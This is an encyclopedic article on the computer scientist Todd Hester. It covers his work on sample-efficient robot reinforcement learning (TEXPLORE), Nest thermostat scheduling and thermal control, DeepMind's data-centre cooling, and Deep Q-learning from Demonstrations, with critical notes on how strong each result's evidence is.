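# Todd Hester: from robot learning at UT Austin to reinforcement learning at DeepMind

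## Career, employers and collaborators

Todd Hester is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2012. He then worked at Nest Labs, which makes a thermostat that learns its own schedule, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and at Amazon. Most of his research concerns the difficulty of using RL outside games and simulators, where it had its best-known early successes and where a program can fail a million times without doing damage. On a robot, or in a building full of people, trials are few and slow, and failures cause damage.

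### Reinforcement learning, with a thermostat as the example

A thermostat is a good example of an RL problem. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the indoor temperature, the weather, and whether the furnace is running. Every few minutes the thermostat takes an *action*, such as switching the heat on. It then receives a *reward*, a number the designers define. They might subtract one point for each minute the furnace runs and three for each degree the room is below the owner's chosen temperature. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a high total reward. If the program also learns to predict the next state (for example, that half an hour of heating in the current weather adds two degrees), that predictor is a *model*.

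Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) give the standard form in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The learning program, or agent, tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to the next state. Real houses don't fit this assumption neatly, because their walls hold heat that a hallway thermometer does not register.

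The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. Model-free methods learn Q-values or a policy directly from experience. Model-based methods learn the model first and plan with it, which tends to require less experience (better *sample efficiency*) but makes the agent vulnerable to errors in the model. Both kinds of method need *exploration*, which means taking actions to learn about them. For example, a thermostat that has never used the small heater alone on a cold night has no data on whether it is enough, and testing it may leave the family cold for a night.

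### Boston and Austin

Hester worked in hardware and medical sensing before he moved into reinforcement learning (RL). His *Curriculum vitae* lists a 2005 degree in computer engineering from Northeastern University and earlier jobs at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Sun Microsystems and Motorola. From May 2005 to June 2006 he was a research engineer at the Motion Analysis Lab of Spaulding Rehabilitation Hospital in Boston. There he used machine learning, though not RL, to predict the clinical scores of stroke and Parkinson's patients from noisy wearable-sensor data. Some of the resulting papers cover how to recognise what a stroke patient is doing with a walking aid. Others use the sensor data to help adjust deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease.

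Hester started at UT Austin in September 2006 and finished his doctorate under Peter Stone in December 2012. His dissertation presented TEXPLORE, an RL algorithm for robots. He also contributed to the university's robot soccer team, which won its league's world championship in 2012. According to *Students*, the UT Austin page that tracks graduates of Stone's group, his first job afterwards was as a research educator in the Freshman Research Initiative. He taught a course on autonomous robots in spring 2013 and had joined Nest by April. That month he also began a year of consulting for the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, developing RL techniques for an application his CV does not identify.

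### Nest: a learned schedule and a model of the house

Hester stayed at Nest until December 2015 and led a team of machine learning engineers there. His CV credits him with developing Auto-Schedule, the feature that learns what temperature a household wants at different times. But Nest shipped the first version in October 2011, a year and a half before he arrived, so his work can only have been on the redesign of November 2014. The white paper on the redesign, Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), lists no authors, but Hester includes it among his technical reports.

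Programmable thermostats save energy only if somebody programs them, and many owners instead leave them on "hold" at one comfortable temperature. In early trials, Nest found that owners were unhappy when the thermostat chose an energy-saving temperature they had never set. It also found that when the thermostat came with a default schedule, people over-corrected and wasted more energy than if it had started with none. So Auto-Schedule starts blank, adapts quickly at first, and keeps to temperatures the owner has chosen.

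The redesigned algorithm treats every turn of the dial as evidence about what the owner wants at that hour on that day of the week. It also treats leaving the dial alone as a sign that the owner is satisfied, and it takes account of the room temperature and whether anyone is home. A patent application that Hester, Minich and Heitz filed the same month describes how the software chooses a schedule. The software keeps a preference function, a set of weights that it updates as it detects new behaviour, then scores candidate schedules against those weights and adopts the highest-scoring one. In one case from the white paper, a household installed its thermostat in mid-December and liked 72°F at nine in the morning, but a few weeks later began turning it down to 69°F. The new algorithm moved the setpoint in response to this change, which the old one would have missed.

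To estimate the savings, Nest's engineers simulated the thermostat's behaviour using dial turns that real households had made in their first four weeks. They used only households that had switched Auto-Schedule off early, so that the turns reflected what people wanted and not their reactions to a learned schedule. The new version saved 23.1% on cooling and 19.5% on heating, against 17.0% and 13.9% for the old one. These savings are relative to a thermostat held constantly at the 90th percentile of the temperatures that the user chose. That comparison is generous, since a family that already turns the heat down by hand at bedtime gets part of the saving without any learning. A decade later, Google Nest's own *Nest thermostat Energy Savings* (2025) criticises other makers for a similar method, measuring against a constant 72°F, and recommends comparing customers' actual energy use before and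 after installation.

Nest had already done some of that in *Energy Savings from the Nest Learning Thermostat* (2015), which draws on three studies of utility bills. The savings there were smaller, about 10–12% of heating use and 15% of cooling use, according to a summary by the Californian gas utility SoCalGas. These figures compare the whole thermostat with whatever the household had before, so they do not isolate the effect of the schedule. The better measure of Hester's redesign is probably the gap of roughly six percentage points between the old and new versions on the same logs, because the generous baseline affects both.

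Nest also ran a six-week field trial in late summer, telling all participants that they had a new version but giving it to only half of them. Those who had it adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often. In a later survey, 46% of them preferred the new version, but so did 36% of the people who still had the old algorithm, which limits how far the survey can be trusted. Nest published neither the number of participants nor a significance test. Google Nest's *An introduction to learning* still describes Auto-Schedule for the Thermostat E and for Learning Thermostats up to the third generation, but the fourth generation learns in a different way.

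The second project is closer to Hester's doctoral work. A schedule sets the target temperature, but the thermostat still needs a way to determine when to run the equipment. Nest's *Thermal Model and HVAC Control White Paper*, which Hester also lists among his reports, describes the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) software that Nest sent to its thermostats in autumn 2015 to do this. Most thermostats use "bang-bang" control. They run the heating until the temperature reaches the top of a band around the target, for instance half a degree either way, then wait until it falls to the bottom. The band is the same for a draughty house and a well-insulated one, and the controller doesn't account for a warm afternoon ahead or an upcoming change in the setpoint.

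Nest's replacement learns a separate model for each home. The thermostat starts with no information about the house's size, layout or leakiness, and has to work from the indoor temperature and humidity, the state of the HVAC system and local weather data. The engineers split the model into two layers. The inner layer represents the thermal dynamics inside the house, while the outer layer represents how weather and equipment affect the house and how all of this affects the sensor readings. Nest tested predictions one hour ahead on 1,000 houses with heating in winter and 1,000 with cooling in summer. Compared with the previous model, the number of homes with a prediction error under 1.8°F rose by more than 60% for heating and more than doubled for cooling. *Persistent Thermal Model and Method of Using Same* (Verhoeven and Hester, 2017), a patent application filed in August 2015, covers related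 work on modelling a building's internal temperature.

With a model, the thermostat can plan. Suppose the setpoint rises and a heating system with a weak and a strong stage has to warm the house from 71.5°F to 76°F. The controller simulates several options: the weak stage only, the strong stage only, one and then the other, or a sequence that stops early to avoid overshooting. It scores each option on the predicted temperature and on running time, weighted by how much power each stage draws, and begins the best one. A few minutes later it repeats the calculation with fresh readings. Control engineers call this model predictive control. According to Hester's account of his time at Nest, the thermostat could also learn to cool the house before a utility's electricity rates went up.

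In RL terms this is a model-based method because it combines a learned model with planning, although the white paper never uses the phrase "reinforcement learning". Nest describes no step in which the thermostat tries an action only to learn what happens, which seems a sensible omission for a home product.

Nest's simulations predicted modest energy savings of 3.8% for multi-stage heating, 5.4% for multi-stage cooling and 6.5% for heat pumps, with little change for ordinary single-stage systems. They also predicted that the temperature would stay 16% closer to the target in heating and 20% closer in cooling. Each simulation covered one random day in January 2015 or July 2014. Nest does not specify how it simulated the house. If it used the same thermal model that the controller planned with, the figures are optimistic, because a planner performs best when the house behaves exactly as its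 model predicts.

### DeepMind: an applied team and Google's cooling plants

Hester moved to DeepMind in January 2016. His CV lists him as a Staff Research Scientist, but much of his job was leading other people's work. On his university web page, he writes that he leads the London applied research team, a group of twelve research scientists and engineers who bring machine learning into Google products and do research on the obstacles to this. According to his CV, he also belonged to a small group of leads who set the direction for some 90 people. His team worked on recommender systems, industrial controls, maps and robotics, among other things. His papers on learning from demonstrations and on safe exploration date from the same years.

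The one public project he singles out on that page is the use of machine learning to cool Google's data centres more efficiently. The task is like controlling a home thermostat, but larger and harder in almost every respect. A house has one dial and a furnace with one or two stages, whereas Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a Google data centre as a system with so many sensors and actuators that its scale is a problem for standard RL algorithms. They also list cooling plants among the systems that are too complex to model properly. Without a good simulator, an agent has to learn from the real plant's data and explore there too. Logs from the plant's previous controller are usually available and can be used to train a first policy, but the owners tend to require a minimum level of performance before they let a new policy run the plant.

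The documents show that Hester worked on the project, but not which part was his. A patent application titled "Optimizing data center controls using neural networks", published in July 2018, lists six inventors in this order: Richard Evans, Jim Gao, M. C. Ryan, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, Jonathan Scholz and Hester. The order of names on a patent is weak evidence about who did what, but together with Hester's own wording ("one public project I have worked on"), it suggests that he contributed to the project but didn't start it. DeepMind obtained a first US patent from this work in May 2020 (TREA's *Todd Hester*, a listing from a patent database) and a second in December 2023, more than two years after Hester left (TREA's *Todd Andrew Hester*).

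Hester also worked on predicting arrival times in Google Maps during this period. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021), on which he is fifth of seventeen authors, describes a travel-time predictor built on a graph neural network, a kind of network suited to data made of linked points, such as road networks. Google put the predictor into service, and in cities such as Sydney it cut bad arrival estimates by more than 40% compared with the system it replaced. The project used prediction rather than RL, which fits the team's brief to improve products by whatever method worked.

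### Amazon

The date of Hester's move from DeepMind to Amazon is uncertain by almost two years. The April 2019 paper on real-world RL lists him at DeepMind in Seattle, so he had already left London. His CV, whose newest items are from June 2019, still gives DeepMind as his employer, as does his undated web page, which he seems not to have updated since. A footnote in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes his share as work done during his time at DeepMind. The footnote doesn't prove that he had left by 2020, because the paper was revised after it was first posted in March of that year, and the footnote may have been added in a revision. The first firm date for him at Amazon is 29 March 2021, when the company filed a patent application with Hester as first inventor. The Google Maps paper of August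 2021 also lists him under Amazon.

Amazon's *Sensor data fusion using cross-modal transformer*, the patent that came out of that filing in March 2024, describes a way to combine data from cameras, depth sensors, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) in one transformer, a neural network that weighs each piece of its input against all the others. This gives each sensor's data context from the rest. The added context helps with tasks such as detecting objects or predicting that a robot or autonomous vehicle will need an emergency stop, even when the sensors are poorly aligned.

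UT Austin lists Hester's current job as "Applied Scientist Manager, Amazon". The page is maintained, since it includes graduates from August 2025, but its entries are undated and some are old, including one that still describes a 2018 to 2020 committee term as in the future. His page on the bibliography site dblp, last updated in December 2025, lists no papers after 2021. He may well still be at Amazon, but the dated evidence that he worked there is from 2021, since the 2024 patent is based on a filing from that year.

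### Collaborators

Stone was Hester's main co-author up to 2013, and they published a last journal article together after Hester moved to industry. During his DeepMind years, Hester published repeatedly with three other co-authors and once with Gal Dalal.

Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and Hester are both named on the data centre patent, a paper on learning from demonstrations, and the two papers on the obstacles to real-world RL. Dulac-Arnold worked at Google Brain in Paris in April 2019, and the later real-world RL paper lists him at Google Research, also in Paris.

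Daniel Mankowitz, at DeepMind in London when both papers appeared, was the third regular author on the subject. He also led a study with Hester on policies that keep working when the real system differs from the one they were trained on, as when a thermostat's model of a house is slightly wrong.

Gal Dalal was first author of the 2018 paper that introduced the safety layer, a final step that corrects an agent's action before it can break a limit. The paper is the only one in Hester's bibliography that he co-wrote with Dalal.

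Matej Vecerik, who also publishes as Mel Vecerik, co-authored that paper too, along with four more of Hester's from the DeepMind years. He was first author of the two in which robot arms learn to insert parts, starting from human demonstrations.

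## Learning on robots from few trials

In his doctoral research, Hester studied how a robot could learn a task by trial and error before it broke. Many RL methods need thousands or millions of actions. In *TEXPLORE*, a web page about his thesis work, Hester points out that a robot would probably wear out, overheat or run down its battery first. The main test of the TEXPLORE algorithm was learning to control a car's speed.

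### Four requirements and a slow brake

The car was an Isuzu VehiCross with computer-controlled gears, steering and pedals. The program had to bring it to a target speed and hold it there. Ten times a second, the program received four numbers (current speed, target speed, and the positions of the accelerator and brake) and chose one of five actions: move either pedal up or down by a tenth of its range, or do nothing. At each step it lost ten points for every metre per second between the car's speed and the target.

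In *TEXPLORE*, the main journal article on the algorithm, Hester and Stone (2013) list four requirements for a job like this. The program must learn from few actions. It must handle continuous states, because a car can travel at 4 m/s, 4.1 m/s or anything in between. It must cope with delays. On this car a motor pulls the brake pedal with a cable, and the pedal starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again near its target. If the program brakes and then does nothing, the first action may cause the car to lose most of its speed during the second. Finally, the program must keep acting while it learns, since it can't pause to compute when the vehicle ahead brakes. Hester later included these requirements in a list of nine.

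Earlier methods met some of the four requirements. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, picks actions almost instantly but needs to try a great many to learn. PILCO, a model-based method, learned to control a pole on a cart from very little data, but it needed ten minutes of computation for every 2.5 seconds of movement. In the slides for his thesis defence, *TEXPLORE*, Hester (2012) grades 17 existing methods and gives none full marks. The grades are his own and not entirely consistent with his other work. In the slides he credits Dyna, an older method that relearns from stored experience, with sample efficiency, but in the article he and Stone do not.

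Robots need to learn from few actions, but to guarantee a near-optimal policy, an agent has to try every action in every state at least once. With N states and A actions, that takes at least N × A trials, and the proven bound is far higher. Hester calls a task "time-constrained" if the agent gets fewer than 2NA actions in its lifetime, roughly a hundredth of what the bound requires. For the physical car, that limit was 33,550 actions, or just under an hour of driving. No algorithm can guarantee the best policy with so few actions unless it assumes something about the task. TEXPLORE assumes that an action has similar effects in similar states.

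### How TEXPLORE chooses an action

The algorithm first learns to predict how an action will change the state and what reward it will bring. It uses a separate decision tree for each number in the state and another for the reward. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the state and the action (is the speed above 3 m/s? is the action "more brake"?) and ends in a prediction. The trees predict changes in the state because changes generalise across states better than absolute values do. Pressing the accelerator adds about as much speed at 4.1 m/s as at 4 m/s, so a tree can predict the effect at 4.1 m/s even if the car has never travelled at that speed. For continuous quantities, each branch ends in a small linear equation instead of a single value. With little data, a tree has few tests and generalises very broadly, and it gains more tests as data come in.

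To predict the whole next state, TEXPLORE multiplies the separate predictions:

P(Δs | s, a) = P(Δs₁ | s, a) × P(Δs₂ | s, a) × … × P(Δsₙ | s, a)

This makes the simplifying assumption that the numbers in the state change independently of each other, and the dissertation includes an extension for cases where that assumption fails. Still, when Hester and Stone tested seven kinds of model on 10,000 random transitions from a car simulator, trees with linear equations predicted the next state best. Gaussian process regression, the model PILCO uses, predicted the reward better but the next state poorly.

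A single tree can easily generalise wrongly from so little data, so TEXPLORE grows several, which together make a random forest. In the car experiments each tree received each new experience with a probability of 0.6, and the algorithm hid some inputs at random whenever a tree chose its next question. The trees therefore tend to disagree where data are thin. The planner gives them all equal weight:

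Q(s, a) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here m is the number of models in the forest, and Rᵢ and Pᵢ are model i's predictions of the reward and the next state. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over all the models.

Suppose a known action is worth 3, and five trees predict the value of an action the agent has never tried. If two trees predict 10 and three predict 0, the average is 4, so the agent tries the new action. If only one tree predicts 10, the average is 2, so the agent takes the known action.

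R-MAX, a well-known model-based method, would try the new action in both cases, because it assigns the highest possible reward to anything it has tried too few times. BOSS would try it too. Like TEXPLORE, BOSS keeps several models, but for each action it uses the one that predicts the best outcome. Both R-MAX and BOSS eventually find the best policy, but a robot can fall while they search for it. Hester and Stone give the example of a humanoid that learns to kick by shifting its weight. For a shift of 4 cm, three trees predict a fall, with a reward of −1,000, and two predict a successful kick, with a reward of 20. The average is −592, so TEXPLORE avoids the shift. BOSS plans using the reward of 20 and keeps trying the shift. However, TEXPLORE cannot predict a fall until the robot has fallen once.

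The drawback is that TEXPLORE may never find a good option. If an untried action is worth 10 but no tree predicts more than 3, the agent has no reason to try it, so the trees get no data that could correct them. Hester and Stone accept this because, with few trials available, they would rather the agent learn a good policy quickly than take too long to find the best one.

In an earlier symposium paper, also called *TEXPLORE*, Hester and Stone (2012) say that exploration targets states that are both promising and uncertain. But the averaging rule contains no bonus for uncertainty, so five trees that all predict 4 lead to the same choice as the two-against-three split above. Disagreement among the trees helps only indirectly, by keeping a few high predictions in the average while there is little data.

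To handle the slow brake, TEXPLORE gives each tree the last k actions as extra inputs. With k = 2, a tree can learn that the car slows now if the program pressed the brake two steps ago. The user only has to supply an upper limit on the delay, because a tree can ignore inputs that don't improve its predictions. With these actions added, the state again contains what the agent needs to predict the next state, as an MDP requires. But with five actions and k = 2, the agent has to plan for 25 times as many states.

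Value iteration, the classic planning method, recalculates the value of every state and would be too slow for this. TEXPLORE uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search called UCT, which simulates possible futures only from the state the car is in. At each simulated step it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 2 · r_max/(1 − γ) · √(log c(s) / c(s, a))

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, c(s) counts the planner's visits to the state and c(s, a) counts how often it chose that action there. The second term favours actions that the planner has rarely sampled. This exploration happens inside the model, so it puts no wear on the car. The planner can stop at any moment and still have an answer, which improves with more simulations.

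Updating the forest and planning can still take longer than the time between actions. In *A Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Robot Control*, Hester, Quinlan and Stone (2011) solve this by splitting the work into three parallel threads. One thread adds new experience to a copy of the model, then swaps the copy in. Another plans continuously from the current state with the latest model. The third records what has just happened and immediately returns the best action found so far. The car gets its commands on time, although they may be based on a model that is some steps out of date.

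They measured the effect on mountain car, a simulated benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The first attempt took 1,541 seconds with exact planning, 142 seconds with tree search alone, and under 20 seconds with the three threads. The threaded version needed at most five more attempts than the slower versions to learn the task. It found the best policy within tens of attempts, while Dyna took about 650 and Q-learning about 22,000.

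### Penalty kicks and a world title

The robot experiments began with soccer and RL-DT, a simpler forerunner of TEXPLORE that used a single tree for each prediction instead of a forest. In *Generalized Model Learning for Reinforcement Learning on a Humanoid Robot*, Hester, Quinlan and Stone (2010) used RL-DT to teach a Nao, a humanoid 58 cm tall, to aim a penalty past a stationary goalkeeper. At RoboCup 2009, the annual robot soccer championship, teams in the Nao league had scored only 7 of 90 penalties. RL-DT explored the options it had tried least until its model predicted a reward of at least 40% of the maximum.

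The robot stood on its right leg behind the ball. It could shift its left foot 4 mm outwards or inwards, or kick. It earned 20 points for a goal and lost 2 for a miss, 20 for a fall and 1 for each shift.

In simulation, RL-DT, Q-learning and R-MAX each had 30 runs of 100 attempts, with the ball always in the same place. RL-DT earned significantly more reward per attempt than either of the others from the 5th attempt to the 34th, after which R-MAX caught up. R-MAX was the most reliable in the end, settling on one of the two best policies in all 30 runs, compared with 28 for RL-DT and 18 for Q-learning. When the ball's position varied, Q-learning led at first because it quickly learned the easy positions, but RL-DT learned the harder ones too and overtook it within 1,500 attempts.

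On the physical Nao, Hester and colleagues ran a single learning trial, with no other method for comparison, and the reward rose much as it had in simulation. They also tested a policy from the simulator on the real robot, where it scored 7 times out of 10, compared with 85% in simulation. They suggest that the gap came from small errors in placing the ball and from the real ball rolling less straight. Chance could also explain it, since a kick that scores 85% of the time will score seven or fewer out of ten nearly one time in five.

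Hester's team, UT Austin Villa, won the world title in 2012. It was the university's first in this league, according to Norman, who covered the win for the computer science department. Barrett, Genter and colleagues (2012) report in *UT Austin Villa 2012*, a paper Hester co-wrote, that the team also won the US Open that year. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have had much to do with either win. Barrett and colleagues attribute the victories to better vision software, a simulator for testing how the robots work out their position, a walking program from other teams, new kicks and new strategies.

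### The car, in simulation and on the road

Hester and Stone compared TEXPLORE with other methods in a simulator that reproduced the brake's delay. Each method had 1,000 ten-second drives with random starting and target speeds, and results were averaged over 50 runs. After the 24th drive, TEXPLORE earned significantly more reward than BOSS, PILCO, R-MAX, Q-learning and another method that samples from several possible models. Without the extra inputs for delay, TEXPLORE learned a poor policy, and another technique that assumes a fixed delay did not learn the task at all.

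The averaging rule contributed less to TEXPLORE's advantage on the car. Hester and Stone also tested versions that kept TEXPLORE's forest and changed only how the agent explored. A version that relied on one randomly chosen tree for each drive did about as well as the average of all the trees. Versions that sought out uncertainty, or relied on the most optimistic tree, did significantly worse. So the advantage probably came mostly from the trees' ability to generalise and from not exploring too much. Averaging did better than the single random tree in Fuel World, a simulated grid where the agent has to find a cheap filling station on the way to its goal, but Hester and Stone designed that task to bring out differences in exploration.

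In the 2011 experiments, Hester and colleagues also compared the learned controller with the car's previous, hand-tuned one. In simulation, the learned controller began to outperform the old one after 350 drives, or about an hour. This comparison favours the learned controller because the old one was tuned for the real car, not the simulator.

The physical trials were much smaller. With Hester inside the car, TEXPLORE learned to accelerate from 2 m/s to 5 m/s and hold that speed. It succeeded within 11 drives, or less than two minutes of driving, in all five trials, and four trials took only 7 drives. An earlier version had taken 18 drives, or three minutes. At first the program acted more or less at random. Then it pushed the accelerator or the brake to the floor for a few seconds at a time, before starting to track the target speed and drive more smoothly.

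Because of the time, cost and danger involved, Hester and Stone tested no other method on the real car. The trials show that two minutes can be enough for one starting speed and one target, but the evidence that TEXPLORE outperforms other methods comes only from simulation. *The Open-Source TEXPLORE Code Release for Reinforcement Learning on Robots* (Hester and Stone, 2014) provides the code for any robot that runs ROS, a widely used set of robot software. It leaves two problems for later work: actions that vary continuously, such as an exact pedal position, and states that the sensors reveal only in part.

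### Curiosity

TEXPLORE's main weakness, the good option that no tree predicts, calls for a different kind of exploration. In the last part of his thesis Hester added intrinsic rewards, which are points the agent receives for learning something, whether or not it helps with the task. His variant TEXPLORE-VANIR uses two of them:

bonus = v · D(s, a) + n · δ(s, a)

D measures how much the trees disagree about the result of an action. δ is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in which the agent has already taken that action. The second term accounts for states so far from the data that all the trees may agree and still be wrong. The weights v and n set the strength of the two terms.

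Hester tested the variant in Light World, a simulation in which the agent must find a key, use it on a lock and leave through a door. Only the exit earns points, so an ordinary agent has nothing to guide it there. Over 3,000 steps, TEXPLORE-VANIR earned significantly more than plain TEXPLORE, R-MAX and agents using several other kinds of bonus. The task suits TEXPLORE-VANIR because keys and locks give off coloured light that the agent can sense, so unusual readings lead it to useful objects. But on the simulated car, a bonus for disagreement had made the results worse. Hester concluded that the best way to explore depends on the task, and the thesis includes another variant that learns which way suits a given task. He and Stone extended the curiosity work in their last joint journal article, in 2015.

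### Learned models since the thesis

Neural networks have largely replaced random forests as the learned model in this line of research. Trees work well when the state is four carefully chosen numbers, but a camera image contains many thousands, and each pixel alone carries little information. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela, Danijar Hafner and colleagues used a network that compresses a robot's sensor readings and predicts the future in that compressed form. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. As in TEXPLORE, learning and acting ran in parallel.

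More recent models can also learn from data that other robots collected. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, the system could plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The robot needs no practice of its own, so this method needs fewer trials than Hester's. But planning took about 16 seconds per action, while the car in Austin needed a new command every tenth of a second.

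## Learning from demonstrations

TEXPLORE began each task with no data, but many real systems, like Google's cooling plants, have logs from an earlier controller and no accurate simulator. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) designed DQfD for this situation in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. The algorithm first learns from a small set of demonstrations, so it performs reasonably from its first action, and then improves by trial and error.

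The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict which action the demonstrator took in each state. This requires no rewards, but without them the network can't learn that another action would have worked better. Its errors also compound, because one wrong move can lead to a state that no demonstration covers. If RL follows the imitation, the agent also learns from rewards and can end up better than the demonstrator. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had already combined imitation and RL, but it learned from 30 million expert moves and could plan ahead using the rules of the game. DQfD had at most about 75,000 recorded actions per task and no model to plan with.

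### How DQfD works

DQfD extends DQN, DeepMind's earlier algorithm for playing Atari games from the screen image. DQN trains a neural network to output a Q-value for every action. For each step, it moves the network's prediction towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so it can learn from the same step many times.

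DQfD trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before the agent takes any action. Q-learning by itself fails at this stage because the data are too narrow. For example, if the logs come from a driver who always brakes at red lights, the network still outputs a value for accelerating at a red light, but no data constrain that value, and it may be high. The target for the previous state uses the best value in the next state, so an arbitrarily high value raises the target, and further updates spread the error to earlier states. The error persists during pre-training because the agent can't accelerate at a red light and receive the low reward that would correct it.

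Hester and colleagues therefore add a large-margin loss, which pushes the value of the demonstrator's action above all the others:

J_E(Q) = maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the demonstrator's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has a value of 2.5, the loss is 2.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.3. If the demonstrator's action stays at 2.0, the loss reaches zero when the best alternative falls to 1.2. When the best alternative is at 1.5, the loss is still 0.3, although the agent would already choose the demonstrator's action.

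The margin loss only compares actions within one state. Adding 100 to every value in that state would leave it unchanged, so on its own it would give RL a poor starting point. DQfD combines it with three other losses:

J(Q) = J₁(Q) + λ₁J₁₀(Q) + λ₂J_E(Q) + λ₃J_L2(Q)

J₁ is the usual one-step Q-learning loss, which ties the value of each state to that of the next state. J₁₀ is the ten-step version. Its target is the sum of ten discounted rewards and a discounted predicted value, so a reward can affect the value of a state ten steps earlier in a single update. J_L2 penalises large network weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise the small data set. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, and λ₃ is 0.00001.

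After pre-training, the agent starts to act. It picks a random action 1% of the time and otherwise the action with the highest value, and adds the results to the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new experience replaces the agent's oldest experience but never the demonstrations. The margin loss still applies only to the demonstrations, so that the agent isn't trained to imitate its own early mistakes.

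During training, DQfD samples steps from both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. The probability of sampling a step is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is the network's last prediction error on that step and ε is a small bonus, set to 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own steps. If the network predicts a demonstration step and one of the agent's own steps perfectly, DQfD samples the demonstration about 16 times as often. If both have an error of 1, the ratio is only about 1.3. The mix therefore changes automatically during training, although the bonuses have to be chosen by hand. On the hardest games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, the share of demonstrations grew over time. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

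### Forty-two Atari games

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using demonstrations from a person who played each game between three and twelve times. They compared it with a network trained by imitation alone and with a baseline, a strong version of DQN that had the same network and ten-step returns but no demonstrations. DQfD scored higher than the baseline in 41 of the 42 games over the first million steps, and the baseline needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD surpassed the best demonstration in 14 games, while the imitation network did not do so in any.

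The long-run results are more mixed. In the paper's table of scores for each game, which uses each method's best stretch of three million steps, DQfD beats the baseline in only 20 games. The baseline, which saw no demonstrations, also surpassed the person in 11 of the 14 games where DQfD did, probably because the person was easy to beat in those games. Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are rare and random play almost never finds them.

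| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | Baseline | Imitation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hero* | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| *Private Eye* | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| *Breakout* | 79 | 308 | 275 | 3.5 |
| *Video Pinball* | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

*Hero* is the strongest evidence for combining imitation with RL, because the combination far outperformed either one alone. In *Private Eye*, adding RL to imitation brought no improvement, and in *Video Pinball* the agent did far better without demonstrations.

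Hester and colleagues tested the algorithm with parts removed on two games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q-Bert*. Without the margin loss, the agent's scores started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt the early scores almost as much. On the same two games, DQfD also did better than three earlier ways of adding demonstrations to DQN. One of them only filled the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and let the agent overwrite them. Hester and colleagues conclude from this comparison that DQfD is the better choice for any real-world application with this kind of data, but results from two video games are weak support for such a broad claim.

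In *Observe and Look Further* (2018), Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, including Hester, combined DQfD with 128 copies of the agent playing in parallel. They dropped the pre-training, fixed the share of demonstrations at a quarter of each training batch, and applied the margin loss only to the best demonstration. They also changed how the network learns values, so that the agent could take account of rewards about 1,000 steps away instead of 100. With a larger network, the agent beat an average human player in 40 of the 42 games and completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Pohlen and colleagues call it the first deep RL algorithm to do so, but *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) notes that a paper on learning from YouTube videos makes the same claim. Without demonstrations, scores collapsed in games with rare rewards. In some games that an agent can explore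 well by itself, the demonstrations hurt performance. Removing the margin loss made little difference this time, so the demonstrations seem to have helped mainly as extra experience.

The Atari results are weak evidence about physical systems. DQfD is meant for machines that have logs but no simulator, and an Atari game is itself a simulator. The agent could lose any number of times, and the researchers could tune their settings on six of the games before the main runs. The player and the agent also had the same 18 actions, and the logs contained every reward, while the logs of a cooling plant may omit something the operator saw or heard. The plant's owner would also compare a new controller with the old one rather than with an untrained network, and in 13 of the 42 games DQfD never beat even the worst demonstration.

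### From games to robot arms

An agent with 18 actions can compute the value of each and choose the one with the highest value. A robot arm with seven joints has infinitely many actions, because each joint can turn at any speed within its range. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) therefore builds on DDPG, an algorithm with two networks. The *critic* estimates the Q-value of an action, and the *actor* outputs the action. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

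Like DQfD, their version, DDPGfD, keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently, gives them a priority bonus and mixes one-step with multi-step returns. It also makes 40 learning updates for every action the robot takes, to learn more from each trial. It has no pre-training and no counterpart to DQfD's margin loss, so the demonstrations serve only as experience.

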